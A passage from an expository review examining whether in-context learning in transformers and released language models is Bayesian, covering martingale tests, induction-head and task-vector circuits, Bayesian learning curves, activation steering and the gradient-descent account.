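The evidence for these stages is uneven. The average overlap between keys was 0.052, against 0.082 for the random vectors in Agarwal and colleagues' baseline. But the standard formula for random directions in 192 dimensions gives about 0.058, which would leave little difference to explain. Removing a layer shows that the network needs it, but not what the layer calculates. The curve shows that the activations reflect how uncertain the prediction should be, but nobody tested whether moving a point along it makes the prediction more certain.

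The pairing task also requires less than the phrase "hypothesis elimination" suggests. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, but a device that crosses used outputs off a list matches the Bayesian predictor exactly, which may be why the LSTM also succeeds. Agarwal and colleagues do say their claim is about "the input-output function the transformer computes", and their accuracy figures support it much better than the geometry supports the three stages. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), analyses how training could produce such a structure.

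One of their experiments shows how to distinguish procedures that give similar results on familiar prompts. They trained a version of the transformer with no attention in its last two layers. Its error on the hidden Markov models was 0.0016 bits at 20 tokens, but 1.79 bits at 50 tokens, about 60 times that of the full transformer. The two networks had learned almost the same function on sequences of the training length, but they computed it by steps that broke down at different rates on longer sequences.

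### The same evidence in different symbols

A Bayesian reasoner's conclusions don't depend on the names of things. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses this to test networks that have to infer what kind of rule a prompt follows. Half of the prompts followed an arbitrary pairing of 16 symbols, and half followed a rotation, which arranges the symbols in a circle and moves each one by the same number of places. If 2 goes to 5 and 7 goes to 10, both have moved three places. An arbitrary pairing would produce that match only one time in 15, so after these two examples the probability of a rotation is 15/16, or 0.94.

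When the symbols were always the numbers 0 to 15, a transformer's average error was 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence, with a header that listed their order around the circle. The evidence was the same as before, but the network failed completely, with an error of 1.28 bits, and it still failed when they made it 112 times larger. New symbols that kept the same meaning throughout training caused no difficulty. Symbols that changed meaning in every sequence also caused no difficulty if the network could recognise the rule by matching symbols, without doing arithmetic. One such rule swaps symbols in pairs, so that if A goes to B then B goes to A.

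In further tests, a network trained only to decode the header got every answer right, but one that had to decode it and then do the arithmetic was right 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A computational-level account treats the two versions of the task as the same problem with the same solution, so it can't explain why one is so much harder. The explanation has to come from how the network represents the symbols and which steps it can learn to combine.

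### Four predictors and their circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy linked particular Bayesian predictors to particular parts of a network. They randomly drew a fixed number of ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They then trained two-layer transformers on sequences from these chains and compared the networks' predictions with those of four predictors.

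Each of the four predictors combines one of two priors with one of two statistics from the prompt. The prior is either the list of training chains or the distribution they were drawn from, as with the memorizing and generalizing predictors for regression. The statistic is either how often each state occurs or how often each state follows each other state. The second statistic contains more information, so the two predictors that use the first are Bayesian only in the limited sense that they make the best use of a restricted summary.

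To find the circuit behind each predictor, Gibson and colleagues split the network into attention and feed-forward blocks and replaced the signal between two blocks with its average value, one connection at a time. If the predictions barely changed, that connection wasn't needed.

| Prior | Statistic | What the circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution behind the chains | Single states | Averages over the sequence and turns the average into a prediction |
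| Distribution behind the chains | Pairs of states | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next |
| List of training chains | Single states | Averages over the sequence, then uses the result and the current state to retrieve a stored chain |
| List of training chains | Pairs of states | Encodes each pair, averages the codes, and uses the result to retrieve a stored chain |

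The circuit that looks up earlier occurrences of the current state is an induction head, which researchers had already found in language models. After the sequence A B A C A B A, it assigns probabilities of two-thirds to B and one-third to C, based on what followed the earlier As. This procedure uses no list of hypotheses and no gradient step, and it resembles the device that counts coin tosses.

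The induction head alone does not quite match the Bayesian predictor. Gibson and colleagues drew the chains from a distribution that treats all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, so the Bayesian predictor effectively adds one to each count, as Laplace's rule does. This gives B about 3/13, C about 2/13, and each of the other eight states about 1/13. Converting the induction head's average into this prediction requires the number of earlier As, which the average leaves out, so a later part of the network would have to supply it. The difference between the two predictions shrinks as the sequence grows.

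The memorizing circuit for pairs provides the kind of evidence that the 2022 probes lacked. Gibson and colleagues call the average of its codes a task vector. They inserted the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into the network while it processed a sequence from another, and the network then predicted according to the first chain. They also trained linear probes to read the posterior probability of each chain and the sequence's transition statistics from the task vector. The results suggest that it encodes the posterior. A summary of the evidence about which chain produced the sequence therefore controls the prediction, as the Bayesian account at the algorithmic level requires. A stricter test would shift the task vector part of the way from one chain to another and check whether the prediction becomes the correct weighted average of the two chains' predictions.

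Which circuit a network learned depended on more than which predictor had the lowest loss. With fewer than about 94 training chains, networks memorized without generalizing first. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they generalized first and memorized later. Above that, Gibson and colleagues expect them never to memorize, though they extrapolated this threshold from training times. Near 94 chains, networks trained on the same task distribution from different random starting weights learned different circuits, and some had formed no induction head after 50,000 training steps.

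Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold by how quickly each circuit is learned, since whichever becomes useful first receives most of the later improvement. To test this, they slowed the learning of the generalizing circuit without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of the chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. The formula by Wurgaft and colleagues weighs the predictors' losses against their complexity. Slowing one circuit changes neither, so the formula could fit the slowed networks only if its parameters were refitted.

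Different circuits can also compute the same function. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that could encode pairs, average the codes and decode the result, but could not form an induction head. When the average could hold about 100 numbers, enough for all the transition probabilities between ten states, and the training chains were varied enough, this network approached the best generalizing predictor too. So a close match with that predictor would not show which circuit a network used.

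### Layers that choose what to measure

Raj and Reddy's study tries to connect the Bayesian account with the steps that layers carry out. They limit the total information that the examples can share through attention, and ask when it helps to spread it over several layers. A single layer has to measure features of the hidden coefficients that are fixed in advance, while with several layers each measurement can depend on the results of earlier ones. For a normal prior this makes no difference, because the remaining uncertainty depends on what the network measures and not on the results.

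They therefore designed a prior where the results do matter. Each possible set of coefficients corresponds to a path down a tree that branches in two at every level. The sign of the first coefficient determines which of two others is non-zero, the sign of that one determines which of the next four is, and so on for eight levels. A network that measures one level at a time can use each result to choose the next measurement. A network that must choose all its measurements in advance can measure a combination of all the coefficients at a level, but including every possible branch weakens the signal. In one setting with noise of 0.1, the signal at the fourth level is 0.25 for the step-by-step strategy and 0.09 for the fixed one, which the noise hides.

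Most of this held in trained networks. On the normal prior, deep and shallow networks did equally well. On the tree, a one-layer network with feed-forward blocks matched the best fixed strategy Raj and Reddy could find, and deep networks with the same limit on shared information did better. Deep networks still fell short of the step-by-step strategy, and the researchers ruled out weak feed-forward blocks as the reason.

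Raj and Reddy also intervened on the keys, which determine what the network measures in each layer. They recorded the keys for one set of coefficients and inserted them while the network processed examples from another. The error was large when the two paths separated near the top of the tree and the swap began in an early layer, but the swap made little or no difference when the paths separated near the bottom or it began late. One would expect this pattern if early results determine later measurements, and it would be hard to explain if the layers measured the same things for every prompt.

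Raj and Reddy say that they "make progress towards bridging the gap" between the Bayesian account and mechanisms such as gradient descent. Their theory uses the posterior to define the best measurement at each layer, so it is a resource-rational analysis of the network's steps. The theory describes what the best possible network would do, so it still needs to be checked against trained networks. The trained network in this case follows the right kind of strategy but does not reach the best result.

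### What the procedures mean for the levels argument

In Gibson and colleagues' networks, the levels argument works largely as its defenders say it should. We can state which Bayesian predictor a network approximates and then describe the circuit that computes it. For pairs, the induction head supports the Bayesian account only as a description of the function the network computes, while the task vector also supports it as a description of the procedure. Neither circuit performs gradient descent, so a claim that the network used it on those prompts would be wrong at the algorithmic level, however well the Bayesian predictor described the outputs.

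Other networks do not meet the argument's condition. One-layer networks on regression and the transformer that had to do arithmetic with changing symbols do not compute the optimum, and Raj and Reddy's deep networks miss it by a smaller margin. The two accounts are therefore not both true of these networks in the sense the argument requires.

It is harder to tell which procedure deep networks use for linear regression. Their outputs match the Bayesian predictor, but Newton's method, many gradient steps and a direct calculation can all produce those outputs. Fu and colleagues' comparison of layers is evidence against plain gradient descent but doesn't rule out the faster methods. Choosing between the remaining methods would require altering a partial estimate in a middle layer, as in the example with 0.947, and checking whether the later layers correct the change at the rate that one of the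 methods predicts.

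## Tests on released language models

Released language models learn from web pages, books and other ordinary text, so their prior is unknown and researchers have no exact Bayesian predictor to compare with the models' answers. Researchers can still test a consequence of Bayesian inference that holds for every prior, or estimate a prior from some of a model's answers and use it to predict others.

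### Predictions that should not drift

Researchers have tested the martingale property more directly than any other consequence of the Bayesian account. Suppose a model sees some coin tosses and predicts the probability that the next one is heads. It then generates that toss itself, the result is added to the prompt as if it were real, and the model predicts again. The generated toss carries no new information about the coin, because the model produced it from the tosses it had already seen. The new prediction may be higher or lower, but its average over many repetitions should equal the first prediction.

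Laplace's rule passes. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a generated toss moves its 0.667 to 0.692 or 0.615, and since heads come up two times in three, the average is 0.667 again. In general, for any number of observed tosses n and any k:

P(toss n+1 is heads | first n tosses) = P(toss n+k is heads | first n tosses)

The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. Every Bayesian predictor that treats the tosses as exchangeable satisfies this equation, whatever its prior over the coin's bias, so one clear violation is evidence against all of them as descriptions of the model.

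The device that bets on the leading side of the coin fails because its average prediction changes. If heads lead by one, it gives heads a probability of 0.9, but after one generated toss its average prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a rule that isn't Bayesian about a coin with a constant bias can also pass. The rule that corrects its estimate by a fixed step of 0.1 goes from 0.667 to either 0.7 or 0.6, which again averages 0.667 when weighted by the rule's own probabilities. A model that drifts violates a condition that this kind of gradient descent also meets.

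### Three experiments on exchangeable data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) built their tests on this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They imagine a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift, its forecast for patient 51 depends on whether it fills in that patient first or last, although the order of patients is arbitrary.

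They used three kinds of artificial data:

- **Coin tosses.** The prompt described independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then listed 20, 50 or 100 results. The true bias was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- **Normally distributed numbers.** The numbers had one decimal place, a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which was really −1, 0 or 1.
- **Symptom and disease.** The prompt listed patients with and without a fever, and whether each had a made-up disease. The disease affected 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one.

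The models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4. For the coins and numbers, each model generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data.

Falck and colleagues then ran two checks. The first compares the averages of the first and second halves of the continuations to detect drift. The second tests whether a generated value is related as strongly to the next value as to one several places later, as it should be if order is irrelevant. To estimate how much variation to expect by chance, they ran the same checks on continuations from a Bayesian predictor with a very flat prior.

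| Data | Length of continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Half the data | Mostly within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 was often outside it |
| Coin tosses | Twice the data | Frequent violations |
| Numbers with mean −1 | Half the data | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Symptom and disease | Half the data | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

So the good fit on short continuations was found mostly with coins. The models also often passed with numbers whose mean was 0, but not with a mean of −1 or 1. GPT-3.5 did pass at −1, but that doesn't make it Bayesian. The numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71, and a Bayesian predictor that knows the true variance is 1 can't have a predictive variance below 1, because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance. When the coin continuations were ten times as long as the data, Llama 2 and Mistral drifted steadily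 towards one side of the coin.

A third check measured a model's uncertainty about the bias by the spread in the proportion of heads across its continuations, much as predictive Monte Carlo does. For an ordinary Bayesian predictor, seeing four times as many tosses roughly halves the spread. The spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few tosses. A Bayesian predictor would need a strong prior close to the true bias to be that confident so early, but such a prior would also have kept the spread small after more tosses, and GPT-3.5's spread did not stay small.

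The two instruction-tuned models, which had extra training to follow requests, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suspect the tuning is the cause, since GPT-3.5 resembles the large GPT-3 in most other ways. They also trained the small GPT-3 further on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, after which it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks.

### How much deviation to allow

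A transformer's design doesn't force it to obey the martingale property, so Falck and colleagues did not expect a perfect score. They explain that small slips accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, 22% of 25-step continuations contain at least one, and 63% of 100-step continuations do. They therefore kept the continuations in their main tests fairly short and removed outliers.

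They also worked out how large an error would matter in practice. The second check provides a way to calculate the model's posterior variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For a fair coin after 50 tosses, this variance is about 0.005. An error of that size would make the calculated uncertainty meaningless, so the acceptable error has to shrink faster than 1/n. They marked a margin of 0.1/n in their full results for coins, or 0.002 after 50 tosses.

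They judged the violations much larger than an approximation would produce, and concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian. The long coin continuations are the weakest evidence for this, since by their own reasoning a rare error could cause a violation there. The failures on short continuations of numbers and patient records are harder to explain away. Numbers are a harder test than coins, though, because the model has to get several tokens right together for each one.

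### What the violations refute

The tests measure outputs, so they bear first on the claim about the function. They show that, on these prompts, the models' predictions don't equal those of a Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable. They also rule out any procedure that would guarantee such predictions, such as keeping a weight for every possible bias and updating the weights exactly by Bayes' rule.

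But the martingale property follows from exchangeability, and a reasoner can follow Bayes' rule without assuming exchangeability. For example, someone who has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses might be 95% sure that the coin is an ordinary one with a 0.667 chance of heads, and give the other 5% to a trick coin that behaves the same way until toss 20 and always lands heads from then on. They now give heads a probability of 0.667 on the next toss and 0.683 on toss 20, so their predictions drift even though they follow Bayes' rule.

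This matters for the original Bayesian account because the concepts in Xie and colleagues' theory are hidden Markov models, in which order matters. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't strictly match the hypothesis they tested, though they argue that its other assumptions bring it close. But the prompts described the tosses as independent, and a reasoner who understood that should have ruled out trick coins. Anyone who wants to defend the Bayesian claim by proposing a more unusual prior would have to specify that prior and then predict the drift in new tests, as psychologists had to with human subjects.

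A different defence gives up exactness. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out an exact match but say that the important question is how much predictive accuracy they cost. They measure this in bits of extra loss. After 256 tosses, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, had a loss 0.020 bits per toss above the Bayesian predictor's, and a version twice the size was 0.011 bits above. (They first mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions.)

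These increases in loss look tiny, but large errors in probability can add little to the loss. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.667 and a model gives 0.60 when the examples come in one order and 0.733 in another. This large order effect adds only about 0.015 bits per toss to the Bayesian predictor's expected loss of 0.918 bits. Chlon and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B's probability of heads was off by about four percentage points on average. After 256 tosses, the Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about the coin's bias is only about three points. The model predicts coin tosses well, but its error is as large as the uncertainty someone would be trying to measure if they wanted to know how sure it is about the bias.

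A plain frequency count gives a probability of zero to anything it hasn't seen yet. With only a few examples, the models' predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to this count. They were about equally close to Laplace's rule, which is also Bayesian. By 256 examples all these methods nearly agree, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

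Chlon and colleagues also investigated the cause of the order effects. Transformers receive a signal for each token's position, since attention alone ignores order. When the researchers restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, though the loss rose slightly. Small transformers that they trained without a position signal showed no order effects. The way the network is built therefore explains at least part of the departure from the Bayesian function.

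They also found that Qwen2.5-7B's activations contain the number of heads and the number of tosses. Taking the part of the activations that carried these counts from one prompt and inserting it while the model processed another restored about 88% of the difference between the two predictions. Inserting random directions had no effect. This suggests that the model predicts coin tosses from running totals, much as the counting device does, without needing a probability for each possible bias.

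### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Falck and colleagues' three experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on multiple-choice questions. Each model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. A model with settled beliefs should give each option the same average probability on the first answer as on the twentieth.

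The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. In the coin experiments, by contrast, short continuations did better. Kim and colleagues compare the early drift to a warm-up period and suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it can't express at first. They add that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

The accuracy figures from Kim and colleagues raise a doubt about the coherent belief. Llama answered 78% of one set of common-sense questions correctly when asked once, but accuracy fell to 50% when they estimated its belief from a long run of repeated answers. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt first restored accuracy to 78% and reduced the drift. The repeated answers did level off, but they would also level off if the model mostly copied its own recent answers, and copied answers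 are not evidence about the question.

*BayesBench* (2026) gave models up to 100 tosses, one per turn of a conversation, from coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared their predictions with Laplace's rule. The predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently became too confident and moved towards 0 or 1. A cautious prior could explain the smaller models' predictions, at least early on. It's difficult to find a sensible prior that explains the larger models' predictions, because 75 heads in 100 tosses should lead to a prediction close to 0.75 unless the prior rules out such coins.

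*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the idea to a model's written reasoning. If reasoning responds only to new considerations, the starting belief shouldn't predict which way the belief will move. This tests rational reasoning in general, not learning from examples, so it bears only indirectly on the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

### Learning curves

Evidence in favour of the Bayesian account comes mostly from how performance improves as a prompt gets longer. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a curve from Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two tasks, and the right answer has probability 0.9 under the task in the prompt and 0.1 under the other. If the right task starts with a prior of only 0.01, the Bayesian predictor gives the right answer these probabilities:

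| Examples seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

As examples are added, the model seems to learn little, then a great deal, then little again. With a stronger prior, the rise comes after fewer examples. Arora and colleagues multiply the number of examples by an efficiency number, so an example can count for more or less than one Bayesian update.

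They compared this curve with three that have no Bayesian motivation, first on small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, then on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error divided by the average value, so lower is better.

| Curve | Artificial text: later points predicted from the first 5% | Released models: fit to the curve |
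|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Logistic | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian curve best predicted the later points on artificial text, and the priors it recovered were roughly equal across the five concepts, as in the training data. On released models, the four curves performed almost equally well, with the logistic one slightly ahead. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian reading but that they haven't proved it, because other curves fit equally well.

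The two bodies of evidence barely conflict. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, so it doesn't cover the order of different examples, and a model that failed every check by Falck and colleagues could still have a learning curve like this.

### Examples and steering in one formula

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) change a model's activations as well as its prompt. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. Researchers make the vector by averaging the activations on prompts that show some trait and subtracting the average on prompts that show the opposite.

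Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Up to 128 examples in the prompt showed answers that fitted a certain personality, such as one that finds life meaningless. Bigelow and colleagues treat each answer as the result of a belief about which personality is in play, and propose that examples add evidence while steering changes the prior:

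log odds of the personality = b + a × (steering strength) + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log prior odds without steering, and a, γ and α are fitted to the model's answers. With invented values of b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the odds become even after 36 examples. Steering with strength 1 reduces this to 16 examples, and equally strong steering in the opposite direction raises it to 64.

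The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to switch the model's behavior. It did similarly well on a task that didn't involve personality, in which the labels for positive, negative and neutral sentences had been swapped.

This is a stronger result than a good fit to a learning curve, because the formula could have failed. Steering might have mattered less after many examples than after a few, but the effects of steering and of the examples added up on the log-odds scale. Two features make the formula less Bayesian than it looks. First, exact updating on independent examples adds the same amount to the log odds each time, so α should be 0. If α is 0.5, 16 examples provide only 4 times as much evidence as one. Second, the prior b is estimated from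 the answers, since nobody can observe it in the training data. A statistician could write the same equation as an ordinary logistic regression without mentioning beliefs.

The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to groups of people who look optimal even though their individual members don't, the same problem as with the life-span medians. They leave open which algorithm does the updating. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, stopped working as predicted when it was too strong, and had no clear effect on one of the other models they tried.

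### Errors that point to a prior

Some results help explain a model's errors more than they test whether it is Bayesian. For example, McCoy and his co-workers found that GPT-4 counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. GPT-4 would get these scores by picking the more probable answer if it had only a rough sense of the count, with a typical error of 1.08 letters, considered only 29 and 30, and started with odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of 30.

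That calculation uses two adjustable numbers to match two scores, so the match proves nothing. A real test would take the prior from how often each number appears in ordinary text, estimate the noise from some counts, and predict the scores for the rest. The finding dates from the GPT-4 generation of models. The same group later reported that o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored much higher overall but still did better when the right answer was a probable one.

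Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths reported in 2024 that the probabilities stated by language models, also of the GPT-4 generation, break the rules of probability. For example, the chance of rain with wind and the chance of rain without wind must add up to the chance of rain, and the models' judgments often violated such identities in the way people's do. When the models were asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of intermediate probability.

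Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few cases, count them and correct the count for the small sample. For example, if rain with wind happens in 3 of ten imagined cases and rain without wind in 2, Laplace's rule gives estimates of 4/12 and 3/12, which add up to 0.58, but the estimate for rain is 6/12, or 0.50. The estimates are incoherent together, even though each is a sensible use of Bayes' rule on a small sample.

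This is an attractive explanation of the mistakes, and such shortcuts would be reasonable under resource-rational analysis. It also means that incoherent answers can't simply count as evidence against a Bayesian procedure, or coherent answers as evidence for one. A model's stated probabilities also don't show how well it predicts the next token.

### The same kind of test for gradient descent

Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi raised a similar challenge to the learned-algorithm account in a paper first released in 2023, which tested whether the link to gradient descent holds in models trained on ordinary text. They pointed out that the earlier evidence came from networks trained specifically to learn from examples, and that the weights in the hand-built constructions differ from those of real language models.

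Shen and his co-authors then compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with using gradient descent to update its weights on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. The order of the examples also affected the two methods differently. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent was still an open hypothesis.

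Order effects are a problem for both accounts. A gradient step computed on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, as does the Bayesian predictor for exchangeable data. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time with a fixed step does depend on order, but it gives more weight to recent examples, so an order effect in a released model supports it only if recent examples also have more influence in that model.

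A defender of the gradient-descent account can fairly reply that von Oswald and colleagues claimed only that the network fits a much smaller model in its activations, not that a prompt has the same effect as changing all of the network's weights. But this reply leaves the small model's starting point, loss and step size unspecified for LLaMA, and these are as easy to adjust after the fact as a Bayesian's prior. To test the claim on a released model, someone would have to fix all three using one set of prompts and then predict the model's answers to another.
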